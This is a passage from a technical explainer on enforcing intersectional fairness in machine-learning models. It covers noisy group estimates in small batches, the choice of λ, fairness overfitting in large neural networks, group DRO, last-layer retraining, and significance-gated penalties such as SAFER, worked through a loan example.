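Checking the result may still require dividing people into groups. Lee and colleagues trained with exact ages but split age into three ranges to measure how much predictions differed between groups.

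### Estimating group rates from small batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, which makes group rates hard to estimate. A batch of 64 from the loan data contains about six Black women, of whom about two have a positive label if the labels are past decisions. If their true acceptance rate is 30%, the rate in a batch typically differs from it by about 18 percentage points. About one batch in seven has no Black woman with a positive label, so the group's rate for equal opportunity can't be calculated from that batch.

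These errors do not cancel out over many batches, because the gap is squared, so positive and negative errors both increase the penalty. Suppose a lender decides every application by tossing a fair coin. It treats all four groups equally, but in batches of 64 its mean squared gap averages about 0.02, as much as the real unfairness in the loan table. Using scores that vary less than yes-or-no decisions reduces the problem but does not remove it.

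The simplest remedy is to use all the training data at every step, as Foulds et al. and Giuliani and Lombardi did in their experiments. When the dataset is too large for this, Foulds et al. recommend estimating epsilon on a separate development set.

Another remedy is a running average. After each batch, the program updates its estimate for every group:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × rate in this batch

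This is about as precise as averaging 19 batches, so the typical error for Black women falls from 18 points to about 4. But the old batches reflect earlier versions of the model, so the estimate lags when the model changes quickly. Giving more weight to the latest batch reduces the lag but increases the noise. If a group is missing from a batch, the program can leave that group's estimate unchanged.

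Lee and colleagues use a version of distance covariance that corrects for sample size. If the predictions are independent of the attributes, the estimates average zero over many batches, though individual estimates can fall slightly below zero. The correction may explain why the penalty worked on the insurance data with batches of only 128, which contained on average about six people from each of the 20 intersections of gender and region. On COMPAS, they chose batches of 256 for the concatenated version and 1,024 for the joint one after trying different settings.

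### What does λ promise?

The value of λ sets how much prediction loss the designer will accept to reduce unfairness by one unit. It does not set a maximum gap, so the same λ can leave a large gap on one dataset and almost none on another, depending on how much accuracy is lost by closing it.

Suppose the lender's prediction loss is the share of applicants it gets wrong, and its penalty is the mean squared gap over the four intersections. If λ is 1, accepting one more Black woman at first reduces the penalty by about as much as one mistake adds to the loss. This reduction acts as a bonus for accepting her, and it shrinks along with the gap. Suppose also that closing the gap completely requires a bonus worth 0.4 of a mistake, and that the required bonus rises steadily from zero as the gap closes. Training will then stop with Black women about 6 points below the overall rate, or about 0.8 points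 below it if λ is 10. The reductions method can close the gap completely because it keeps raising a group's dual weight as long as a gap remains.

The right size for λ depends on the units of the penalty. Foulds and colleagues set λ to 0.1 when penalising epsilon and to 1 when penalising the size-weighted violation, while Lee and colleagues used values between 10 and 40. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the ratio of the prediction loss to the penalty in a model trained without the penalty. If such a model had a prediction loss of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.021 for the lender, λ would start near 29.

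Lee and colleagues choose λ by experiment. They set aside part of the training data, train models with a range of values, and compare accuracy with how far the groups' distributions of predictions differ. On COMPAS, they tried values from 0 to 80 in steps of 5 and averaged ten runs for each. Raising λ from 0 to 5 gave most of the improvement in fairness. After choosing a value, they retrain the model and test it once on unused data. They advise against choosing λ by testing for statistical significance, because in a large dataset even a trivial difference between groups is significant.

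A designer with a definite limit in mind can set τ and let λ adjust, as Giuliani and Lombardi do. This is closer to a constraint, but the limit applies to one overall number. Training a neural network also doesn't always find the best solution, and a model that meets the limit in training may not meet it on new data.

For this reason, neither a fixed λ nor a limit on the total guarantees fairness to a particular group. Suppose the lender moves 20 acceptances from Black men to white men. Half of the men in each group now get a loan, and the mean squared gap falls from 0.021 to 0.011, but the lender still accepts only 30% of Black women. With 1,024 intersections, one group's gap makes up an even smaller part of the average. A penalty on the worst group avoids this averaging but is sensitive to chance in small groups, so SAFER, the penalty in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, concentrates on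 gaps with statistical support. A lender that wants a fixed limit on the gap for Black women has to give them their own constraint, with its own λ, and check their acceptance rate on new data.

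## Which of these methods still work when the model is a large neural network?

A large neural network can fit its training labels perfectly, which makes most of the methods described so far less effective. Suppose the lender trains a network on past loans until it predicts every one of them correctly. It then accepts everyone who repaid and nobody who defaulted, so the error rate is zero for Black women, white men and every other group. The network therefore satisfies equalised odds on the training data, and the constraint has no further effect. On new applicants the network will make mistakes, and it may make far more of them in one group than in another.

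A demographic parity penalty behaves differently because it doesn't depend on the labels. If the labels are the past decisions in the loan table, a network that reproduces them all still accepts 30% of Black women and 70% of Black men. The penalty therefore stays above zero, and the network can reduce it only by getting some training labels wrong. This protection is only partial, because a large enough network can close the gap in the training data by memorising 20 more Black women to accept, without learning a rule that would close it for new applicants.

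Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) examined the problem in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* using MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that aims for equal opportunity. They trained networks to identify blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks miss blond men far more often than blond women. The table shows the gap between the two miss rates on new photographs, in percentage points, for networks of different widths.

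| Width | Can fit the training labels perfectly? | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only the narrowest network, and even there it left a large gap. In networks wide enough to memorise the data, the training gap fell to zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and the penalty then had nothing left to reduce.

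Many of the networks in the earlier experiments were probably too small for this to happen. Wang and colleagues, for example, used hidden layers of only 30 neurons. Good results with such small networks are weak evidence that a method will work on large ones.

### Why training weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They gave the two classes weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

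A simple case shows why. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident, which means multiplying its outputs by a growing factor s. An example with weight W at distance d from the decision boundary then has a loss of about W × e^(−s × d). For two examples on opposite sides of the boundary, the total loss is lowest when

d₁ − d₂ = ln(W₁/W₂) / s

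Reweighing gave accepted Black women a weight of 1.67 and refused ones 0.71, so the logarithm of the ratio is 0.85. The boundary is noticeably off-centre when s is 1, but the two distances differ by only 0.0085 when s is 100. As s grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint between the two examples, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of this effect in deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

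Example weights can still matter if something stops the network from becoming ever more confident. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect, but the designer has to choose a stopping time or an L2 penalty that gives the intended weighting. Removing examples worked better than giving them less weight, presumably because it changes which examples lie closest to the decision boundary.

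Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than protected groups, but the same argument applies to group weights. FairGrad, which adjusts its weights during training, has a further problem under equalised odds, because the weights stop changing once the gaps between groups disappear on the training data.

The effect may matter less when developers adapt an already-trained language model. Byrd and Lipton also weighted the two classes when training Google's language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically adapt BERT in three or four.

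### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) tries to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so it gains nothing from levelling down. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for large networks that repeats four steps:

1. It measures the loss of each group in a batch.
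2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, so groups with higher losses gain weight.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose each of the four loan groups starts with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1. If the loss is 1.0 for Black women and 0.5 for everyone else, the weight for Black women rises to about 0.26. The updates resemble those of exponentiated gradient, but here a single network is trained while the weights change. This increases training time by less than 5%.

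Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In CelebA, the smallest group was 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The groups there depended on the correct answer and on whether negative words such as "never" were present. The table gives accuracy on new data for the worst-off group.

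| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks memorised their training data, and group DRO made little difference on two of the tasks. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement on any task, though the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 17 points. Strong regularisation (a large L2 penalty or early stopping) made group DRO much more effective. Regularisation did not help ordinary training, which gave up accuracy on the worst group to do well on average. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by up to three points.

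Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training data and new data. In one network trained on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the designer chooses. In the loan data, this adds C/20 for each white group and C/10 for each Black group, so training concentrates more on the Black groups. The added term raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

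Fixed weights also did fairly well once the networks had strong regularisation. Sampling all groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after similar tuning. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

Each of these groups, such as "blond men", combines one attribute with the label, so the results do not directly test intersections of protected attributes. To use the same design, the lender would need eight groups, one for each combination of race, gender and repayment.

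### Reductions without a perfect training program

The reductions method assumes that the training procedure finds the best classifier for any set of weights, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. If the first network memorises its training labels, it has no gaps in error rates between groups on the training data. Under equalised odds, the algorithm can then stop immediately and return that network, which was trained without any fairness adjustment.

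Under demographic parity the gap for Black women remains, and their dual weight keeps growing. At first this changes only the weights of the examples, which have no effect if the network trains for long enough, so it still accepts 30% of Black women. Once the dual weight passes about −0.11, the labels of the Black women the staff refused flip, and the next network accepts all 100 Black women. A mixture that uses this second network 2/7 of the time accepts 50% of Black women in the training data, but it gives each one the staff refused the same 2/7 chance, regardless of her finances.

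Computation and storage are also obstacles. Fairlearn's default settings can require training and storing 50 networks, and running the thousands of rounds in Kearns and colleagues' game would be impractical.

One remedy is to update the network and the dual weights together instead of training a new network for each change in the dual weights. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, combine this with a second idea, which is to measure the constraints on data that the network doesn't train on. Each round of their practical algorithm has two steps:

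1. The network takes one gradient step on the training data to reduce its loss plus the penalties for unfairness, using smooth substitutes for the groups' acceptance or error rates.
2. The program measures the actual rates on held-out data and raises the dual weights of any constraints that the network violates.

The result is still a randomised classifier. Cotter and colleagues saved 100 versions of the network during training, then searched for the best mixture of them. This step comes from *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018). With m constraints, the mixture needs at most m + 1 networks. Demographic parity over the four loan groups has eight constraints, so the lender would store at most nine networks.

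For slower versions of the algorithm, Cotter and colleagues prove a limit on how much unfairness can differ between held-out data and new data. The limit doesn't depend on how complex the network is. It is roughly proportional to √(m/n), where m is twice the number of groups and n is the number of held-out people. Going from four groups to 1,024 makes the limit about 16 times looser, and small groups loosen it further.

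The practical algorithm has no such guarantee, so Cotter and colleagues tested it on two of the datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They compared using all the data for both the network and the constraints with using half for each. Each violation is the number of percentage points by which the worst rate broke its limit, and a negative value means that the rate was within its limit.

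| Dataset | Training | Violation on data used for the constraints | Violation on new data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraints | – | 7.5 | 15.6% |
| Adult | Same data for both | 0 | 1.1 | 15.6% |
| Adult | Separate data | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | No constraints | – | 4.6 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS | Same data for both | −0.5 | 3.8 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS | Separate data | −0.3 | 0.4 | 37.8% |

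The COMPAS results show why measuring constraints on held-out data can help. The unconstrained network exceeded the fairness limit by only 0.4 points on its training data, so constraints measured there had almost nothing to correct. The held-out data revealed the problem, but setting it aside left the network with half as much training data, and it made more mistakes. The constraints covered women, men, Black people and white people, but not their intersections.

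Held-out constraints alone may not be enough for a network that memorises its training data. The program raises the dual weight when held-out error rates differ between groups, but that weight penalises the network only for unfairness on its training data, where the gap is zero. The network also needs early stopping or some other regularisation.

### Keeping the boundary away from small groups

*FIFA* tries to make fairness carry over to new data by requiring larger margins for smaller groups. A margin is the amount by which the score for the correct answer must exceed the score for the wrong one. The network may have seen only a few blond men, so the method tries to leave more room around them for others who look slightly different. The required margin for label y and group a is

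margin = C / ñ(y)^(1/4) + δ(y, a)

Here ñ(y) is the number of examples with label y, adjusted for group sizes. A label with one-sixteenth as many examples gets a first term twice as large. The second term is zero for the largest group with each label, and the designer tunes it for the others. With four intersections and two labels, the designer would have six values to tune.

One experiment combined these margins with grid search on CelebA, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. With a fairness tolerance of one percentage point, ordinary grid search had an equalised-odds violation of 6.7% in training and 20.3% on new images. Adding the margins reduced these to 5.3% and 2.8%. Margins that depended only on hair colour gave a violation of 5.4% on new images, so most of the improvement did not require group-specific margins.

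These results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings by their performance on the test images. The improvement persisted when they retrained the networks 20 times, but they evaluated them on the same test images. It is also unclear why the effect of margins should last when the effect of weights fades. For a confident network, requiring an extra margin of Δ has almost the same effect as multiplying an example's weight by e^Δ. The researchers note earlier work that called for multiplying the scores instead, but argue that their own setting is different.

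### Retraining only the last layer

A large network may already have learned the right features and simply combine them badly. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, therefore keep most of the network fixed:

1. They train the whole network in the usual way.
2. They freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction.
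3. They draw a sample with equal numbers from every combination of group and label.
4. They train a new last layer on this sample with a fairness penalty.

The last layer of a ResNet-18 that makes a yes-or-no prediction has only about a thousand of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, so that layer is much less able than the whole network to memorise a large sample. On CelebA, the balanced sample contained 1,569 images for each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The table shows the gap between men and women in true-positive rate or false-positive rate, whichever is larger, averaged over 20 runs.

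| Training | Gap in training | Gap on new images | Weighted accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer, balanced sample | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer, penalty on unbalanced data | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced sample and penalty | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

The first row shows fairness overfitting, with no gap between groups in training but a 50-point gap on new images. Retraining the last layer removed most of that gap but lowered accuracy by about two points. Some of the remaining uncertainty arises because the test set contains only 180 blond men.

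Mao and colleagues also checked that the frozen features captured hair colour well enough, even for the rare group. An ordinary network classified only 26.8% of its worst-off group correctly. After they retrained its last layer on 428 images that showed only hair, it classified at least 86.3% of every group correctly on other hair-only images.

A balanced sample is much smaller when it has to cover intersections. In the loan table, the rarest combinations are accepted Black women and refused Black men, with 30 people each. A sample balanced across all eight combinations would have 8 × 30 = 240 people, which even the last layer of a large network could memorise. When Al Noman and colleagues retrained the last layers of their hospital network in a similar way, error rates still differed between intersections.

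### An adversary in place of the auditor

Adversarial debiasing is the neural counterpart of the game between learner and auditor. A second network, the adversary, predicts people's protected attributes from the main network's predictions or internal features. The main network learns to predict accurately while giving the adversary as little information as possible. Kearns and colleagues' auditor instead predicts the decisions from the attributes. It also identifies a group that the designer can check, whereas the adversary only provides a training signal for the main network.

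Like the auditor, the adversary must consider combinations of attributes to detect gerrymandering. In the loan table, predicting "white woman" for accepted applicants and "white man" for refused ones is correct 44% of the time, compared with 40% without access to the decisions.

These guesses are never "Black woman", because the white groups are larger. An adversary that estimates a probability for every group does better. The two Black groups account for about 80% of the information the decisions carry about group membership.

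An adversary that receives only the main network's predictions promotes demographic parity. For equalised odds, it also receives the true labels. If the main network has memorised the training data, its predictions match those labels and add no information, so this version also loses its effect.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training on face recognition. To remove information about gender from facial features, they trained a network to alter the features of either women or men until an adversary couldn't tell the two groups apart.

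| Features altered | Adversary's accuracy | Recognition accuracy, men | Recognition accuracy, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points |
| Women's | 44.0% | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points |
| Men's | 56.0% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points |

The method fooled the adversary both times, but recognition became less accurate for both sexes. Altering women's features widened the accuracy gap between them, while altering men's narrowed it by levelling down. Hiding gender also conflicts with equalised odds if men and women have positive labels at different rates. A classifier that can't distinguish the groups accepts both at the same rate, so its error rates must differ between them unless it is no better than guessing.

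### Do penalties hold on new data?

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested penalties on a network that looks for five conditions in chest X-rays. They used AUC to measure how well it ranked patients, and averaged the gap between men and women over the five conditions. The validation set had about 44,700 images, and the test set had 234 labelled by radiologists.

| Penalty, applied to the training data | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
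|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data than no penalty would, but this conclusion rests mainly on the 234 test images. On the much larger validation set, the gaps were small with or without a penalty, which suggests that the penalties did little good or harm. The penalties for equalised odds and demographic parity are also not designed to equalise AUC.

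Applying the penalties to the held-out validation data gave test gaps between 0.054 and 0.091, all larger than without a penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the held-out data as well. Their network trained directly on the penalty computed on those data. In Cotter and colleagues' method, the held-out data affect only the dual weights, so the network has much less opportunity to memorise the data.

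Large networks may also be especially prone to gerrymandering, because changing their decision boundary for one group can affect others. The penalty on differences in loss reduced the gap between men and women for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. These figures again come from the small test set. In face recognition, Cherepanova and colleagues raised the required margin for women and then tested the network on a separate dataset with race labels. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which already had the lowest accuracy, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.

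Regularisation can make penalties useful again. Veldanda and colleagues tried "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the prediction loss falls below a chosen level. The network therefore never fits its labels perfectly, and the fairness penalty still has something to correct. They also tried early stopping. To compare the networks fairly, they set separate thresholds for men and women so that the gap in miss rates was at most 10 points. For the widest CelebA network, the error rates were:

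| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.76% |
| Penalty | 6.07% |
| Penalty and early stopping | 4.70% |
| Penalty and flooding | 4.67% |

With early stopping, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the error from 5.45% to 4.70%, so the penalty itself probably contributed. Flooding helped much less on Waterbirds, where early stopping and L2 penalties worked better. Smaller batches helped only networks that were barely large enough to memorise their data.

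Adjusting the thresholds after training is a useful correction. Wang and colleagues note that methods like this overfit less because they learn only one or two numbers for each group, though the lender must know each applicant's group to use them.

### What each method needs

The experiments above date from 2018 to 2023, and their largest networks are small by the standards of 2026. They show how fairness constraints can fail when a network memorises its data, but not how often this happens in today's large language or vision-language models. None of them enforced fairness across intersections of two or more protected attributes. On this evidence, if the balanced sample is large enough, retraining the last layer is the method to try first because it takes the least compute. Group DRO with strong regularisation is a good alternative when the aim is to help the worst-off group.

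| Method | Extra training | Group labels needed for | Batches | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | None | All training examples | Any size | To choose when to stop |
| Group DRO | Under 5% more time per run | All training examples | Small groups must appear often | To choose when to stop and the L2 penalty |
| Reductions, mixture | One network per round, all stored | All training examples | Any size | To check fairness |
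| Grid search with *FIFA* margins | One network per setting tried | All training examples | 128 in the CelebA test | To tune the margins |
| Simultaneous updates | One run, several versions stored | Training and held-out examples | Large enough to measure each group's rate | Essential, half the data in the tests |
| Last-layer retraining | One short run | The balanced sample | Whole sample at once in the tests | Useful as part of the sample |
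| Adversarial debiasing | A second network | All training examples | Small groups must appear often | To check fairness |
| Penalty | Several runs to choose λ | All training examples | Large enough to estimate each group's rate | To choose λ and when to stop |

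## What can be enforced for groups with only a handful of members?

All the training methods described so far respond to gaps measured in the data, and in a very small group a large gap can be mostly chance. In the loan table, the lender accepts 30 of 100 Black women. If we treat them as a random sample of future applicants, the usual 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100)

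or roughly 21% to 39%. The overall rate of 50% is well outside this range. Now suppose that a group has ten members and the lender accepts three. The rate is still 30%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 58%. The lender may be treating this group like everyone else, or it may be refusing nearly all of them.

A designer can still force a model to accept five of the group's ten applicants in the training data. That closes the gap in that data, but it is very weak evidence of how the model will treat the next ten applicants from the group.

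### Some groups will look badly treated by chance

Checking many groups makes the problem worse because a test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 fairly treated groups. An auditor who tests 228 groups should therefore expect about 11 false alarms even if the lender treats every group fairly.

Suppose a lender decides every application by tossing a fair coin, and ten two-valued attributes divide the applicants into 1,024 intersectional groups of ten people each. We should expect the lender to refuse all ten members of about one group. A training method that penalises the worst gap would concentrate on that group, even though its members were refused by chance.

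The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With 1,024 groups, each group's threshold is about 0.005%. If coin flips decided the applications, all ten members of a group would get the same answer about 0.2% of the time. That is well above the threshold, so the test would not flag a lender that deliberately refused everyone in a group of ten.

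The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags. The auditor ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the lender treated the group like everyone else. The limit for the group in position k is 5% × k / (number of groups), and the auditor flags every group down to the last one that meets its limit. This makes it easier to flag a group when many others also show strong evidence, but it doesn't help when only a single tiny group shows a gap.

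### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues use different tests for large and small groups. Their method first counts the people accepted and refused inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, also used in the interval above. Black women in the loan table only just qualify, with 30 acceptances.

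The Wald test can fail badly in small groups. On the Adult data, one intersection had only two members in the test set, both girls under 18. The Wald interval for their gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the group, which is zero if the classifier gives both members the same answer. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave the same interval.

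For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test with four steps:

1. It adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts, so that no count is zero.
2. It draws many sets of population shares that are plausible given these counts.
3. It calculates the gap between the group and everyone else for each draw.
4. It takes the middle 95% of the gaps and reports a violation if zero lies outside this range.

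For the two girls, the range was −19 to +49 points. For the group with three acceptances out of ten, the same method gives a range of 11% to 61% for the acceptance rate.

The test can detect unfair treatment of a small group only when that treatment is extreme. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, the test detects unfairness towards a group of ten only when the lender refuses at least nine of them. With eight refusals, the group's acceptance rate could still be as high as 52%, above the overall rate of 50%. If the lender refuses 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect unfairness towards a group of fewer than 35, even if the lender refuses every member. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for cases with too little data to reject the hypothesis of fairness.

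Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed limit of ten percentage points, using 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. In a large Adult group, their test detected a real gap that was too small to exceed the limit. The choice between the method's two tests changed the result less often. On Adult, the method found 1,097 violations across all groups and splits, compared with 1,159 when it used the Wald test as soon as every count reached one.

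The published algorithm tests each group separately, so an auditor with many groups still has to correct for multiple testing.

### How SAFER penalises only well-supported gaps

SAFER, the penalty in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, uses statistical evidence during training. It takes the gap between a group and everyone outside it, and uses the method of Ferrara and colleagues to calculate a confidence interval for that gap. It then measures unfairness by the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero.

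The table below applies this to the loan data. Its last two rows show two possible results for a group of ten when the lender accepts half of all 1,000 applicants. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Group | Accepted | Gap | 95% interval | Significant excess | Strength of evidence (√Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30 of 100 | −22 | −32 to −13 | 13 | 4.3 |
| White men | 180 of 400 | −8 | −15 to −2 | 2 | 2.6 |
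| Small group | 3 of 10 | −20 | −40 to +11 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Small group | 1 of 10 | −40 | −49 to −9 | 9 | 2.7 |

A network can't train on the significant excess directly, because it depends on yes-or-no decisions. Most penalties replace decisions with scores, but a gap in scores can badly misstate the gap in decisions. SAFER therefore passes each score through a steep curve:

smoothed decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 0.5)/0.05))

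The result is close to 0 or 1 unless the score is near the threshold of 0.5. Suppose everyone in a group has one score and everyone else has another:

| Score in the group | Score elsewhere | Gap in scores | Gap in decisions | Gap in smoothed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 points | 100 points | 76 points |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 20 points | 0 points | 2 points |

No fixed multiple of the gap in scores can be right in both rows. The smoothed version is also inexact. The paper proves an upper limit on its error, but that limit is about 14 points if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

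SAFER then measures the evidence for each gap with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares two explanations of the decisions. One gives the group and everyone else separate acceptance rates, and the other gives them the same rate:

Λ = 2 × [n × D(r(g), r) + n′ × D(r′, r)]

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here n and n′ are the numbers of people inside and outside the group, r(g) and r′ are their acceptance rates, and r is the overall rate. Λ is zero if the rates are equal, and grows with the gap between them and with the number of people. A square root of Λ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the group with three acceptances out of ten, Λ is about 2 × [10 × 0.082 + 990 × 0.00001], or 1.7, and its square root is 1.3.

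The penalty for each group is a smooth version of

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × |gap| / √Λ)

This works as a gate on each group's influence on training. For Black women the penalty is about 12 points, close to their significant excess of 13. For the group with three acceptances out of ten, the second term exceeds the first by about 10 points, and the gate reduces the group's influence to less than a ten-thousandth of its full value.

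SAFER treats the second term as fixed during each training step, because otherwise the network could lower its penalty by making the gap more uncertain instead of smaller. The likelihood ratio also avoids the false precision of the Wald test. Training on a Wald statistic instead concentrated 99% of the penalty in 2.7% of the groups on Adult.

The gate has a side effect. As training narrows a well-supported gap, the gap approaches the gate, which then weakens the pressure to narrow it further. SAFER therefore adds a small ungated term, 0.003 times the average of √Λ over all groups:

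total loss = prediction loss + λ × (gated penalty + ungated term)

If every group is well below the gate, only the ungated term makes the network noticeably different from one trained in the ordinary way. SAFER calculates all these quantities on the full training set because group statistics are too unstable in small batches.

### What SAFER's experiments found

The main experiments aimed for equal opportunity on five datasets. On Adult, 228 groups were defined by combinations of some or all of race, sex, age and native country, with only 4,522 people in the training data. The paper gives the average group size as 20 people, about five of them with positive labels, but it gets these figures by dividing the dataset's totals by the number of groups. Each person belongs to as many as 15 groups, so the true average is closer to 300, though many of the most specific intersections are still tiny.

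The table gives log loss on new data. Log loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the true outcomes, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. Each figure is the best result among settings whose average significant excess was at most half that of an ordinary network. A dash means no setting met this condition.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German credit | Taiwan credit | Health insurance |
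|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Plain penalty on squared gaps | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.536 | 0.453 | 0.522 |
| FAIRRET penalty, version 1 | 0.427 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| FAIRRET penalty, version 2 | 0.462 | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.462 | 0.531 |
| Exponentiated gradient | – | – | – | 0.626 | 0.654 |
| Prejudice Remover | – | – | – | 0.622 | – |
| Adversarial debiasing | – | – | – | – | – |

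SAFER had the lowest log loss on every dataset, though its lead was substantial only on Adult. The comparison favoured SAFER by using the measure it was designed to reduce. The plain penalty's figure for COMPAS is slightly too favourable, because its excess of 0.066 was slightly above the threshold of 0.065.

Exponentiated gradient, the algorithm behind the reductions method, failed to reach the fairness threshold on three datasets. On Adult its average excess was 0.034, worse than the ordinary network's 0.020. This is weak evidence against reductions in general, because the first four methods in the table all trained the same kind of network but not all of the last three did. A method with a different base model may start with more unfairness, but it must still meet a threshold set at half the ordinary network's excess.

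Log loss is also a poor way to judge a random mixture of yes-or-no classifiers. If nine tenths of the classifiers accept an applicant, she has a 90% chance of getting a loan, but log loss scores that figure as if it were an estimate of her chance of repaying it. This problem affects the two log losses that exponentiated gradient achieved, but not its three failures.

On German credit, where an ordinary network had almost no statistically significant gaps, removing SAFER's gate made the model try to correct noise. With λ at 20, its log loss was 0.69, no better than always predicting 50%, compared with about 0.53 for the full version. On COMPAS, where an ordinary network already had significant gaps in most groups, removing the gate made no difference. But with strong penalties, SAFER needed its ungated term there, without which the excess stopped at 0.060 instead of falling to 0.018.

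On Adult, the gate helped only when λ was above 1, while smoothing helped more clearly. SAFER reduced the excess to about 0.001 at a log loss of 0.43 with smoothed scores, compared with 0.57 with raw scores. Much of its lead over the plain penalty on Adult may therefore come from smoothing rather than from significance testing.

The researchers also built artificial data with known gaps. Some groups had a true-positive rate 15 points below that of a large reference group, and others matched it. Among unfairly treated groups with only five to eight positive labels, the plain penalty showed fairness overfitting, narrowing the average gap by 9.0 points in training but only 3.7 on new data. At a similar log loss, SAFER narrowed it by 9.8 points in training and 7.1 on new data. In the groups with the strongest evidence, the remaining excess was 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 without the gate and 4.3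 with the plain penalty. But results varied between runs, and the paper reports no statistically significant differences between the methods at similar log loss.

### What happens to a real gap that nobody can prove?

A significance gate can leave a small group with real unfairness and no correction. In the artificial data, the true gap of 15 points was significant in only a minority of the smaller groups:

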